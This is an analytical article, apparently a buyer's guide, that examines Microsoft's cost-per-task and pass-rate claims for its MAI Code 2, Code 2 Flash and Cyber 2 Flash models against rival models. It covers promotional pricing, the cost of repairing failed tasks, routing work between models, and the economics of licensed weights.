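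Microsoft has not disclosed how much of Opus 5.5's extra token use came from the harness. It could measure this by running the same tasks in Claude Code. Artificial Analysis measures the harness's effect by comparing performance, cost and token use across combinations of agent and model. MAI Code 2 was not yet on its index when Aleinikov reviewed the model two days after the launch.

Running without subagents probably made the tests simpler and easier to repeat, since an agent that delegates can divide the same job differently each time. Subagents could lower or raise the cost of a task. A subagent that searches fifty files and returns only a short answer keeps the files out of the main transcript, which reduces the input to every later step. But each subagent needs its own instructions and may repeat work the main agent has already done. Costs for customers who allow subagents will probably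 differ from Microsoft's figures, possibly by different amounts for each model.

### What an average can hide

Averaging several benchmarks is standard practice, and it protects buyers from a result that depends on one narrow skill. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that gives equal weight to three benchmarks, all related to the ones Microsoft chose. The index uses newer versions of two that Microsoft used, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench 4.1, so its results are not directly comparable with Microsoft's.

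Averages of dollar amounts have a particular weakness, however, which is that expensive tasks count for more. Imagine two benchmarks, one with short tasks and one with long tasks:

| | Short tasks | Long tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.30 |
| Model B | $0.20 | $10.00 | $5.10 |
| A's cost as a share of B's | 50% | 5% | 6% |

An advertisement could truthfully claim that Model A costs 6% as much as Model B, even though a team with mostly short tasks would save only half. The 5% figure for Opus 5.5 could have a similar explanation, because $6.31 is a lot for a coding task and a few very long runs may account for much of it. Separate costs for each benchmark would show whether this is the case, but Spcnet.it reports only the averages.

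The benchmarks can reasonably be weighted in either of two ways, which can give noticeably different averages. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks in the version Artificial Analysis uses, and FrontierCode has 132. If the benchmarks get equal weight, each Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as a FrontierCode task. If a tester pools all the tasks instead, FrontierCode as a whole counts twice as much as Terminal-Bench.

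Luck also affects the cost of a task. Bai and colleagues found that token use could vary up to 30-fold from run to run, according to DoiT. An agent may finish in a few steps if it happens to open the right file first, but search for an hour on another attempt. Artificial Analysis reduces this problem by having each agent attempt every task three times. Neither Spcnet.it nor TrustList gives the number of attempts in Microsoft's tests.

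A 20-fold cost difference across whole benchmarks is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the broad result against Opus 5.5 is reliable. The 35% saving that Microsoft claims for Flash over Luna is small enough that repeated runs might change it substantially.

### A discount on one side

Microsoft used promotional prices, so its figures reflect what customers pay during the promotion. Those figures are relevant to a company choosing a model in November 2026.

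But the discount is temporary, while the rivals' prices in the comparison are not promotional. The next table doubles the costs of the MAI models and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Comparison | Cost per task, promotional price | Share of rival's cost | Cost per task, list price | Share of rival's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.309 | 41% | $0.618 | 81% |
| Code 2 and Opus 5.5 | $0.309 | 4.9% | $0.618 | 9.8% |
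| Code 2 Flash and GPT-6 Luna | $0.052 | 65% | $0.104 | 130% |
| Code 2 Flash and Haiku 5.5 | $0.052 | 16% | $0.104 | 33% |

Microsoft still has a large advantage over Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. Most of its advantage over Sol disappears, and Flash becomes about 30% more expensive than Luna. This last result holds even if the estimated token price for Flash is wrong.

Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash* (2026) promises "production quality at less than half the price". That is true of the comparison with Sol only during the promotion.

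The discount is the easiest of Microsoft's choices to correct for, since that only requires multiplying by two. Nobody outside the company can correct for effort or harness without running the tests again. Effort and harness probably matter most in the comparison with Opus 5.5, where token use contributes a lot to the gap.

### The cost of finding security flaws

Microsoft's claim that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra at under 2% of the cost per task comes from a different test, CyberGym-E2E. The original CyberGym gives an agent the source code of a real program and a description of a known flaw. The agent has to construct an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program, but doesn't have that effect on the repaired version. "E2E" stands for "end to end", which suggests that the newer benchmark leaves more of the process to the agent.

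This kind of work can require reading a lot of code, because a flaw may depend on how distant parts of a program interact. MAI Cyber 2 Flash can take in up to a million tokens at once, four times as many as the earlier MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash.

Microsoft calculated the cost from list prices. Its model's list price is a hundredth of Astra's for every type of token, so caching doesn't create the uncertainty here that it does in the coding comparison. If both models used the same number of tokens, Microsoft's would cost 1% as much as Astra. Microsoft would presumably have advertised that figure instead of "less than 2%" if it could, so its model probably used somewhat more tokens than Astra, and the saving comes entirely from its low token price.

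If Microsoft included Astra's surcharge for inputs above 272,000 tokens in Astra's bill, Cyber 2 Flash could have used even more tokens and stayed below 2%. One customer reported 20% better token efficiency than with several older rival models, according to TrustList, but Astra is not an older model.

This comparison is less reliable than the coding one because the reasoning budgets were unequal. Astra probably had the smaller budget, and with a full one it might have overtaken Microsoft's model, but at an even greater cost. However, TrustList's wording, "a larger rival model using half the reasoning budget", could also mean that Microsoft's model had the smaller budget, which would make its result more impressive. Microsoft gave its model and a rival the same budget in another security test, WebExploitBench, so an equal comparison was evidently possible.

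Readers also need to know whether Microsoft tested the model alone or as part of a larger system, because the result it advertised in July was for a system. CBINEWS (2026), in *微软AI安全新方案*, reported that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, the first model in the series, achieved a 95.95% success rate on CyberGym inside MDASH, Microsoft's framework for finding vulnerabilities. The model handled up to 90% of the requests, and the framework passed the rest to OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4. Microsoft said this combination cost about half as much as leading commercial models.

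The new figure is probably for Cyber 2 Flash alone. TrustList mentions no partner model in the test, and the arithmetic leaves little room for one. Suppose a partner with the token prices of GPT-6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Sol, had handled a tenth of the tokens. Those prices are a fifth of Astra's. Even if the total number of tokens had been no higher than Astra's, the cost would have come to

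0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

of Astra's bill, well above Microsoft's limit. A partner could fit below 2% only if it was much cheaper or did very little of the work.

However, customers will use the model inside a system. In Codename MDASH, it will automatically replace the existing model in one of the product's configurations. If that configuration still sends difficult cases to a larger model, as the July version did, Microsoft's cost of running it will be well above the benchmark figure. With the shares and prices in the example above, the larger model would handle a tenth of the tokens but account for more than two thirds of the cost.

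## How close is the coding performance, and what do failed tasks add to the bill?

In Microsoft's tests, MAI Code 2 was on average almost as successful as its rivals. It completed 63.2% of the coding tasks, against 64.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Aleinikov. All three models failed more than a third of the time. Cost per task includes the tokens used in a failed attempt, but not the work of fixing the failure, which can cost far more.

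### Pass rates by benchmark

The averages hide large differences between MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5.

| Benchmark | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference in points | Code 2's pass rate as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 | 106% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 | 107% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 | 93% |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 | 75% |
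| Average | 63.2% | 65.3% | −2.1 | 97% |

Microsoft's "96% performance" figure is the ratio in the bottom row, rounded down from 96.8%. The company also rounded down the comparison with Sol, from 98.6% to 98%. Each benchmark counts equally in the averages, so Code 2's leads on the first two offset most of its deficit on the others.

Opus's overall lead comes entirely from SWE-Atlas and its questions about large codebases. Without that benchmark, Code 2 would average 69.9% and Opus 67.9%. A team that mostly needs new features and terminal work might therefore lose nothing by switching to Code 2. If half of a team's tasks resembled SWE-Atlas and the rest were split evenly among the other three benchmarks, Code 2 would reach about 90% of Opus's pass rate.

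Code 2's deficits of 0.9 points against Sol and 2.1 against Opus may be due to luck. If each benchmark had about 100 tasks and each model tried every task once, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two averages by around three points. The SWE-Atlas gap is less likely to be luck, because with 124 questions, the number Artificial Analysis uses, two equally good models would differ by 14 points or more only about 2% of the time.

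Opus's result on Terminal-Bench is surprisingly low. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists scores for seven models on the same version of the benchmark, and all of them beat Opus's 78.7%. The lowest score, 81.5%, is from Cognition's older SWE-1.7, which scored only 37.7% on DeepSWE, where Opus scored 69.0% in Microsoft's test. Code 2's 84.6% would also rank second to last in Cognition's table, so GitHub Copilot CLI, the harness Microsoft used, may lower every model's score somewhat. Opus may also have run out of time on some tasks, since Terminal-Bench has traditionally limited how long an agent may spend on each one, and a model thinking at maximum effort can exceed the limit.

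If Opus had scored 90% there, in line with the leading models in Cognition's table, its average would have been 68.1%, and Code 2's average would have been 93% of that. This assumes Code 2's score stays the same, though a different harness might have raised it too.

Microsoft may not have run all four benchmarks in the same way. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Challenges OpenAI on AI Coding Costs* (Jones, 2026) reports that Microsoft ran three of them on its internal platform with Copilot CLI. The exception was probably FrontierCode, which Microsoft also left out of its tests of the smaller models. Microsoft's figure for Opus on FrontierCode is at least close to Cognition's own figure of 54.6%.

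### The smaller models

MAI Code 2 Flash averaged 61.0% on DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, ahead of GPT-6 Luna at 55.1% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 53.9%, as 吴丽 reported. Microsoft undersold the model in its launch announcement, claiming only that it matched its rivals.

Flash's pass rate is 13% higher than Haiku's, though Microsoft AI advertises "12% higher performance" on its product page. The company may have divided the gap by Flash's score instead of Haiku's, which gives 12%.

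On the same three benchmarks, Code 2 averaged 67.0% and Opus 5.5 68.4%. Flash reached 89% of Opus's pass rate, and its average bill of 5 cents was less than 1% of Opus's $6.31. The bills aren't fully comparable because Opus's includes FrontierCode, but that makes little difference with a gap this large. For routine work, Flash may be the better value of Microsoft's two models.

### A vote on front-end design

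Microsoft also compared MAI Code 2 with Sol on front-end work, which covers the parts of a program that users see, such as page layouts, buttons and charts. TrustList reports that 258 annotators, who didn't know which model had produced which result, preferred Code 2's work 64% of the time.

The 64% preference is a clear win and very unlikely to be luck, since the margin of error would be about six points either way if each annotator had voted only once. It is equivalent to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, compared with four points for Microsoft's image model.

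The result is consistent with TrustList's report that Microsoft tuned Code 2 for dashboards and visualizations. But votes on appearance are weak evidence that the underlying code is correct or easy to maintain, and Sol may not have been the strongest model to compare with Code 2. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) ranks models by blind votes on briefs from clients of a freelance marketplace. Opus 5.5 is fourth, having won 73% of its comparisons, and Sol is not in the top four. Microsoft's published preference figure does not cover Opus.

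### Harder problems

Jones quotes Microsoft as admitting that its coding models are "not yet tuned for harder problems", such as basic scientific research and agents that have to keep working for a very long time. Microsoft is selling the models for everyday business programming, and its four benchmarks mostly suit that purpose.

Buyers can't neatly separate everyday work from hard work, and older benchmarks can make a cheap model look closer to the leaders than it is. Cognition's own SWE-2, which is cheaper than the leading models, is an example. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of its benchmark three weeks before Microsoft's launch. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The table combines Cognition's results for both versions with its September results for Terminal-Bench.

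| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | not listed | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 88.3% | 21.5% |

SWE-2 reached 92% of Opus's score on FrontierCode 1.1 but 53% on version 2.0. It beat Astra on the old version of Terminal-Bench but scored less than half as much as Astra on the new one. MAI Code 2 similarly reached 93% of Opus's score on FrontierCode 1.1. It might stay closer to Opus than SWE-2 did on harder tasks, but Microsoft's figures don't support that, and the company's own warning suggests otherwise.

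Microsoft could hardly have been expected to use FrontierCode 2.0 at such short notice. Terminal-Bench 4, however, had been available since at least September.

### Independent tests

No one seems to have independently tested either MAI coding model yet. TrustList looked for independent tests after the launch and found none, so it declined to record Microsoft's figures as scores. Developers on the forum Hacker News were waiting for Artificial Analysis to test Code 2, according to Aleinikov.

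The rival models have a longer record than Microsoft's. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Opus 5.5 a score of 58 and Sol 55 on version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a general measure in which coding makes up a quarter of the score. Cognition singled out Sol for its strong performance relative to cost on FrontierCode 2.0. Microsoft's finding that Sol performs close to Opus is therefore believable.

A test on Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index would be more informative about Code 2. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for attempts that pass by cheating, and publishes how often this happens on FrontierCode. Its benchmarks would probably not favor Code 2. The index leaves out DeepSWE, where Code 2 leads Opus, and gives a third of the weight to questions from SWE-Atlas, where Code 2 trails badly. On Microsoft's own figures, removing DeepSWE lowers Code 2 from 97% of Opus's average to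 93%. The index also uses newer versions of FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, which may not suit Code 2 either.

Customers have reported good results, but Microsoft chose which statements to publish on its product page, and the most striking ones concern customized models. A mobile network operator says its version of Flash outperforms Sol at standard 5G network analysis and is 50 times cheaper. A developer of automated-driving software trained Flash on its own past fixes for violations of MISRA, a coding standard for the car industry. In cases where fixes from leading models had needed human rework, Flash produced fixes that were ready to merge 44% of the time, at less than a tenth of the cost. These results suggest that a small model can do very well on a narrow, repetitive job, but a team using the standard version in Copilot has little reason to expect the same.

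### What a failed task costs

When a model fails, somebody usually has to find out what went wrong and finish the job. A simple formula adds this to the bill:

expected cost = c + (1 − p) × H

Here c is the cost per task, p is the pass rate and H is the cost of repairing a failure. The table applies the formula to Microsoft's average pass rates and bills, with the MAI model at its promotional price.

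| Cost of repairing a failure | MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.31 | $0.76 | $6.31 |
| $10 | $3.99 | $4.35 | $9.78 |
| $50 | $18.71 | $18.71 | $23.66 |
| $100 | $37.11 | $36.66 | $41.01 |
| $300 | $110.71 | $108.46 | $110.41 |

Code 2's 95% saving over Opus falls to 59% if repairing a failed task costs $10, and to about 10% if it costs $100, which might pay for an hour of a programmer's time. At $100, Code 2 still saves almost $4 per task, but most of the total is the cost of people fixing failures, which the choice of model barely affects.

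To find the repair cost at which two models are equally expensive, divide the difference in their costs per task by the difference in their pass rates. For Code 2 and Opus, this gives

($6.306 − $0.309) ÷ (0.653 − 0.632) = about $286

Opus is cheaper than Code 2 only if repairing a failure costs more than $286, or nearly three hours of work at $100 an hour. Sol is cheaper than Code 2 once a repair costs more than about $50, or half an hour of work. Of the three, Sol is the cheapest for any repair cost between about $50 and $462.

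The thresholds look very different for individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Repair cost above which Opus 5.5 is cheaper than MAI Code 2 |
|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | none, because Code 2 passes more often |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | none, because Code 2 passes more often |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | about $150 |
| SWE-Atlas | about $42 |

For work like that in SWE-Atlas, Opus would be cheaper overall if each failure took more than about 25 minutes to repair. These thresholds use each benchmark's own pass rates but average bills across all four benchmarks. If the cost difference on SWE-Atlas were half the average, its threshold would also halve, to about $21.

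The thresholds based on average pass rates are fragile for a different reason. Each is calculated by dividing by a very small gap between pass rates, so a slight change in those rates moves the threshold a lot. If Opus had scored 90% on Terminal-Bench, the $286 threshold would fall to about $122. If Sol's true lead over Code 2 were three points instead of 0.9, its threshold would fall from $50 to $15. If Sol had no lead, Code 2 would always be cheaper. Buyers can conclude that Code 2 is cheaper when failures are easy to fix, but not that it stays cheaper up to any exact figure.

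The same formula strengthens the case for Flash over Luna. Flash costs only 2.8 cents less per attempt, but it also fails about six fewer tasks in every hundred. If a repair costs $10, those avoided failures save another 59 cents per task, about 20 times the saving on the bill. Paying more for Code 2 instead of Flash seems worthwhile once a repair costs more than about $4, but that estimate is rough because the two models' bills cover different sets of benchmarks.

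H is hard to estimate and varies from one failure to the next. Cognition counts a FrontierCode solution as a failure if it has any fault that would make a project's maintainer reject it. Such a solution might need a two-minute correction or a complete rewrite. H could also differ between models, if one tends to produce near misses and another tends to produce plausible code with a serious flaw. The formula doesn't cover failures that nobody notices until the software is in use, which can be much more expensive.

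Failure rates may also be higher on a company's own code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks from private business codebases, with 640 scored attempts. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, had a pass rate of only 38.8%. Ten tasks are too few to represent business programming in general, and the test predates the MAI models. But at that pass rate, if each failed task cost $100 to repair, repairs would add about $61 to the average task, nearly ten times the price of an Opus attempt.

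### Trying the cheap model first

A company doesn't have to choose one model for everything. It can let MAI Code 2 try each task and pass only the failures to Opus 5.5. Code 2 fails 36.8% of the time, so the average cost would be

$0.309 + 0.368 × $6.306 = about $2.63

That is 58% less than using Opus for every task. The saving is smaller than the advertised 95%, but the company gets a second attempt at every task Code 2 fails.

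The combined pass rate should also be higher than Opus's alone. In the worst case, the weaker model on each benchmark would solve only tasks that the stronger one also solves, and the pair would average 67.8%. If the models' failures were unrelated, the pair would average about 86%. The actual rate is probably between the two, because both models are likely to fail tasks that are vague or very difficult.

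However, the $2.63 estimate is probably too low, because the tasks that Code 2 fails are likely to be harder than average, and harder tasks generally take more tokens. If the failed tasks cost 50% more than the average task on Opus, the combined cost would rise to about $3.79. Passing the failures to Sol instead would cost about 59 cents per task on the original assumptions, less than using Sol for everything.

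Trying Code 2 again would be cheaper still. If every new attempt had the same 63.2% chance of success, Code 2 would cost about 49 cents per solved task and Opus about $9.66, so the saving would still be 95%. But a model that makes a mistake about a codebase will often repeat it, so some tasks would never succeed however many times it tried.

Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* describes the same division of labor in MDASH, the company's security framework, which saves its largest models for the hardest problems. Security testing suits this approach because success is often easy to check. If an agent reports an input that crashes a program, the framework can run the program on that input to confirm the crash.

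A benchmark comes with tests that determine whether a solution passes, but in ordinary programming a company has only its own tests and reviewers. Suppose those checks catch 80% of Code 2's failures and wrongly reject 10% of its successes. The combined cost would be about $2.56, almost the same as with perfect checks, so the bill alone wouldn't show that about 7 in every 100 tasks were failures the checks missed.

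Having people check every result is expensive too. At $100 an hour, five minutes of review costs $8.33, which is more than the average Opus attempt costs. Companies that bought Opus, the better model, would still need this review because it also fails about a third of the time.

Failures are probably hardest to detect where Code 2 is weakest. A programmer can test a bug fix by running the program, but there is usually no automatic test for an explanation of how two distant parts of a codebase interact. A programmer who needs to ask for that explanation might not know enough to spot a mistake in it.

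For such questions, choosing the model in advance may be better. Smith lists model routing, the automatic sending of different tasks to different models, among Microsoft's announcements at Ignite. If a company sent SWE-Atlas questions to Opus and the other three kinds of task to Code 2, with equal amounts of each, the average cost would be about $1.81 and the average pass rate 66.8%. That is cheaper than passing failures to Opus, and the pass rate is slightly higher than Opus achieves alone. The company would need to identify only the kind of task, not whether an answer was wrong. The cost estimate again uses average bills, so it would rise if Opus's attempts at SWE-Atlas cost more than $6.31 each.

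## What does the flexible licensing allow, and how does it change the cost?

Microsoft plans to let some companies customize a MAI model and run it on servers they rent in Azure, under an offer called MAI Licensed Weights. These companies would presumably pay by the hour for hardware instead of paying for tokens, so any saving would depend on how heavily they used the servers. Microsoft has not published a price for the license. Most customers will buy the models in simpler ways.

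### Ways to buy the models

| Route | Models | Status in November 2026 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | MAI Code 2, MAI Code 2 Flash | generally available | per token |
| Microsoft Foundry | Decision 1.1 | generally available | not confirmed |
| Microsoft Foundry | MAI Image 2.7 | public preview | per image |
| Microsoft Foundry | MAI Code 2 Flash | limited-access preview | not published |
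| OpenRouter, Vercel, Hermes, OpenCode and Kilo | MAI Code 2, MAI Code 2 Flash | promised, no dates | not published |
| Frontier Tuning | custom versions, including of Code 2 Flash | several named customers | not published |
| MAI Licensed Weights | no list published | selected customers at first | not published |

Moving from Copilot to Foundry may not make tokens cheaper. GitHub (2026) said in August that it billed the previous coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, at the provider's list price, which leaves no markup to avoid. But Foundry lets customers choose between paying for what they use and reserving capacity in provisioned throughput units (PTUs), according to the model's Foundry listing, Microsoft's *MAI-Code-1.1-Flash* (2026). A reservation costs the same whether or not the customer uses it. Microsoft promises that customers can move reserved capacity between models on Azure, so a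 company that switches models can keep using its reservation.

TrustList names the five outside services in the table. OpenRouter and Vercel give programmers access to many companies' models through one account. OpenCode and Kilo are coding agents with their own harnesses, so Microsoft's Copilot figures may not apply to them.

### Custom versions

Frontier Tuning is Microsoft's service for training MAI models further on a customer's own work. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a test or grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Dotson (2026) reported in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* that Foundry customers can now apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data, on computers that Microsoft runs.

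Microsoft does the same for its own products. In July, Microsoft AI said it had trained a small coding model further for Excel, and that the result matched GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a lower cost. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* criticized what appears to be this comparison because Microsoft didn't specify the rival model's version or reasoning mode. According to TrustList, Microsoft has since turned MAI Code 2 Flash into MAI Work Flash, which serves its Microsoft 365 products.

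The most impressive savings in Microsoft's marketing come from customers with custom models. Microsoft AI's product page for Frontier Tuning, *Don't rent a generic model. Tune your own*, identifies the mobile operator and the automated-driving developer from the previous section as AT&T and Woven by Toyota, and adds other examples.

| Customer | Job | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
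| AT&T | standard 5G network analysis | beat GPT-6.1 Sol on tests kept out of the training data | 50 times cheaper than Sol |
| Woven by Toyota | fixing violations of the MISRA coding standard | 44% of fixes ready to merge, in cases where leading models' fixes had needed rework | under a tenth of those models' cost |
| Alaska Airlines | classifying aircraft reports | 91% accuracy, better than Sol | "a fraction" of Sol's |
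| Optimizely | writing code for A/B tests | score rose from 66.1 to 83.6, above Sol's | about a fifteenth of Sol's per successful result |

Low token prices could explain much of AT&T's figure. If the estimated token price of MAI Code 2 Flash is right, its tokens cost one-fortieth as much as Sol's during the promotion. At that price, a custom version would be 50 times cheaper than Sol if it used 20% fewer tokens. At list price, it would have to use 60% fewer.

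Sol is also an expensive baseline for a small model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs a twentieth as much per token, and AT&T did not report whether Luna, or the standard version of Flash, could do the job. It also did not publish the scores, the number of tests, the reasoning effort or what the cost covers. AT&T uses MAI Code 2 for more complex work, for which it reports a "significantly lower price" but no figure.

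The saving also applies only to network analysis. A task that becomes 50 times cheaper costs 98% less, but if network analysis made up a tenth of AT&T's AI bill, the whole bill would fall by 9.8%. AT&T had already cut the cost of coding and some other advanced AI tasks by up to 56% by routing employees' queries to cheaper models, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026).

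Woven by Toyota's result could be worth more money than AT&T's because it replaces human work. If reworking a fix costs $100, solving 44% of these difficult cases saves an average of $44 per case, far more than any of the models cost to run. But Woven counted only cases where the leading models had failed. Any reasonably good model would probably solve some of those, and Woven did not report how often its custom model fails where the leading models succeed. It also did not name the leading models or give the number of cases.

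Optimizely, which sells software for testing website designs, gave the most useful figures because it reported scores before and after training and counted failed attempts in its cost per successful result. If the score is a pass rate and training didn't change the cost of an attempt, the standard model would already have cost about a twelfth as much as Sol per success. Training lowered that to a fifteenth. Most of the saving therefore came from using a cheaper model, and training mainly helped by making that model good enough for the job.

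None of these customers reported what the training cost. Suppose a company spent $100,000 on computing and staff time to build a model that costs one-fiftieth as much per task as Sol. Sol averaged 76 cents per task in Microsoft's tests, so the company would recover the money after about 134,000 tasks. A national mobile network might run that many quickly, but a small software team might never reach that number.

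### Licensed weights

Under Frontier Tuning alone, Microsoft can run the custom model and charge for its use. Licensed Weights also lets the customer operate the model. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) describes it as a way to customize a MAI model and run it in the customer's own Azure account, without Microsoft making the weights public. *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026) reports that the weights may run only in Azure.

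Microsoft's own product page is much less specific. Microsoft AI says that the license will at first be available through "Frontier Company engagements" and refers interested customers to their Microsoft account team. That suggests individually negotiated deals with large companies. Microsoft has not published:

- which models the license covers
- what it costs, or whether the fee depends on use
- how long it lasts, and whether a customer can keep running the model afterwards
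- whether the customer receives a copy of the weights or only control of a server that holds them
- who owns the changes that training makes to the weights

Maldonado links AT&T's 50-fold saving to Licensed Weights, but AT&T mentioned only a "custom version" of Flash. AT&T may be running the model itself under such a license, or Microsoft may be running it for AT&T.

The Azure restriction makes the license much narrower than an open-weight release, which anyone can download and run anywhere. IntuitionLabs (2026) counted at least eight major vendors of open-weight models in September, including Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Nvidia. Users of those models can look for the cheapest servers or buy their own, but MAI licensees have to rent them from Microsoft, which sets the price of both the license and the hardware.

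Microsoft has given developers more access to other models. In June, Suleyman said that the first MAI family would also be available through the hosting companies Fireworks and Baseten, and that developers would be able to tune the weights themselves. In October, Microsoft released a compressed version of its previous coding model for anyone to download, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026). The compression stores each weight in about 3 bits instead of the usual 16, but the company still recommends a machine with more than 120 GB of memory. People who have downloaded it can presumably keep using it after GitHub retires the hosted model. Microsoft has not announced a downloadable version of either new coding model.

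OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer the weights of any model in Microsoft's comparisons, so companies can use GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 only on servers run by the developer or one of its cloud partners. OpenAI did release two smaller open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in 2025. Baseten, which has a commercial interest in hosting MAI models, points out that customers can also fine-tune some closed models, but the results stay on the developer's infrastructure and under its terms. Licensed Weights gives a company more control, though the company still depends on Microsoft.

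European customers may also have to consider the EU's AI Act, which Dobler raised as an issue. A company that modifies a general-purpose model heavily enough can take on some of the developer's legal duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines put the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original model, so ordinary fine-tuning should fall well below it.

### The cost of running the model

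A company that runs the weights itself has a mostly fixed cost, and its cost per task is

(hourly cost of the servers + hourly share of the license fee and staff) ÷ tasks attempted per hour

This formula doesn't include token prices, but the number of tokens still affects the cost. A task that uses twice as many tokens occupies the server for roughly twice as long, so fewer tasks fit into an hour. Failed attempts also take up server time.

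The following example leaves out fees and staff. It assumes that a server costs $60 an hour and can handle up to 300 MAI Code 2 tasks in that time. Both numbers are invented because Microsoft has not published the model's hardware requirements.

| Share of capacity used | Tasks per hour | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | $0.20 |
| 50% | 150 | $0.40 |
| 25% | 75 | $0.80 |
| 10% | 30 | $2.00 |

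On these assumptions, the server costs less per task than Copilot's metered price of 31 cents only if the company uses more than about 65% of the server's capacity. Once the promotion ends, that threshold falls to about 32%. Reaching 65% would take about 142,000 tasks a month, or about 340 programmers each giving the model 20 tasks per working day.

A server that is full for 40 working hours a week and idle for the other 128 costs 84 cents per task, more than the metered price even without the promotion. The company could switch it off when idle and pay only 20 cents per task, but cloud providers usually charge more per hour for that flexibility than for a long reservation. Demand also varies during the day, so a company that buys enough capacity for its busiest hour will have some idle at other times.

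A license fee could outweigh the saving. A fee of $500,000 a year, again an invented figure, would add about $57 to the hourly cost. The server would then cost 39 cents per task even at full capacity, so it could not undercut the promotional price. After the promotion, the company would need to use about 63% of the server's capacity to break even.

The Decoder quoted Microsoft as saying that one of its smaller MAI models runs on older Nvidia chips, the H100 and A100, which "significantly lowers the cost of deployment for Microsoft". If the same is true of the licensed models, customers may be able to rent older servers for less per hour, although these would probably handle fewer tasks in that time.

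A company that pays for its server by the hour can also use spare capacity to let the model retry failed tasks or check its own work. These extra attempts cost almost nothing until the server is full, whereas with per-token pricing the company would pay for each one. They save money whenever they keep a programmer from having to fix the model's mistakes.

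## How long can the price advantage last?

MAI Code 2 will lose most of its price advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol when the half-price promotion ends in May 2027, unless Microsoft extends it. Most of its advantage over Claude Opus 5.5 would remain even after a steep price cut by Anthropic. However, Microsoft and its rivals have been replacing their models every few months, so buyers in May will probably be choosing between newer models.

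### After the promotion

If token use stays the same, Code 2 will cost about 62 cents per task at list price. The table shows how the savings change, based on Microsoft's dollar figures. The last two columns give the break-even cost of repairing a failed task. If repairs cost more than that, the rival is cheaper overall.

| Comparison | Saving now | Saving at list price | Repair threshold now | Repair threshold at list price |
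|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 59% | 19% | about $50 | about $16 |
| Code 2 and Opus 5.5 | 95% | 90% | about $286 | about $271 |
| Code 2 Flash and GPT-6 Luna | 35% | none, costs 30% more | none | see below |
| Code 2 Flash and Haiku 5.5 | 84% | 67% | none | none |

A team that runs 10,000 tasks a month would save about $4,500 a month by choosing Code 2 over Sol during the promotion, and about $1,400 afterwards. The $16 threshold equals less than ten minutes of work at $100 an hour. Many failed tasks take longer than that to fix, so Sol would often be the better buy if its 0.9-point lead in pass rate is real. If the lead is due to luck, Code 2 would still be 14 cents cheaper per task after the promotion.

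At list price, Flash would cost 2.4 cents more per task than Luna, but it completed about six more tasks in every hundred. Flash is therefore cheaper overall whenever repairing a failed task costs more than about 41 cents, which it nearly always does.

Microsoft may also extend the discount. OpenAI promised a promotional price for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, until at least 21 November 2026, and GitHub still listed that price three days later. Google, however, set a firm end date for its discounts on Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon.

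### Newer and cheaper rivals

On the day Microsoft published its comparison, OpenAI replaced the main model in it, GPT-6.1 Sol, with GPT-6.2 Sol. GitHub reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026) that the new model caught nearly twice as many real issues in code review as its predecessor in early testing. Willison (2026) noted in *99 posts tagged "llm-pricing"*, a blog's record of model prices, that the two models' tokens cost the same, $2 for input and $10 for output. Microsoft could hardly have tested GPT-6.2 Sol before publishing, but its AI product page still used GPT-6.1 Sol for comparison on 2 December.

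GitHub said that GPT-6.2 Sol used fewer tokens than earlier GPT-6 models, but not how many fewer. If it needs 19% fewer tokens per task than GPT-6.1 Sol, Code 2's saving at list price disappears. During the promotion, it would take a 59% reduction to eliminate the saving.

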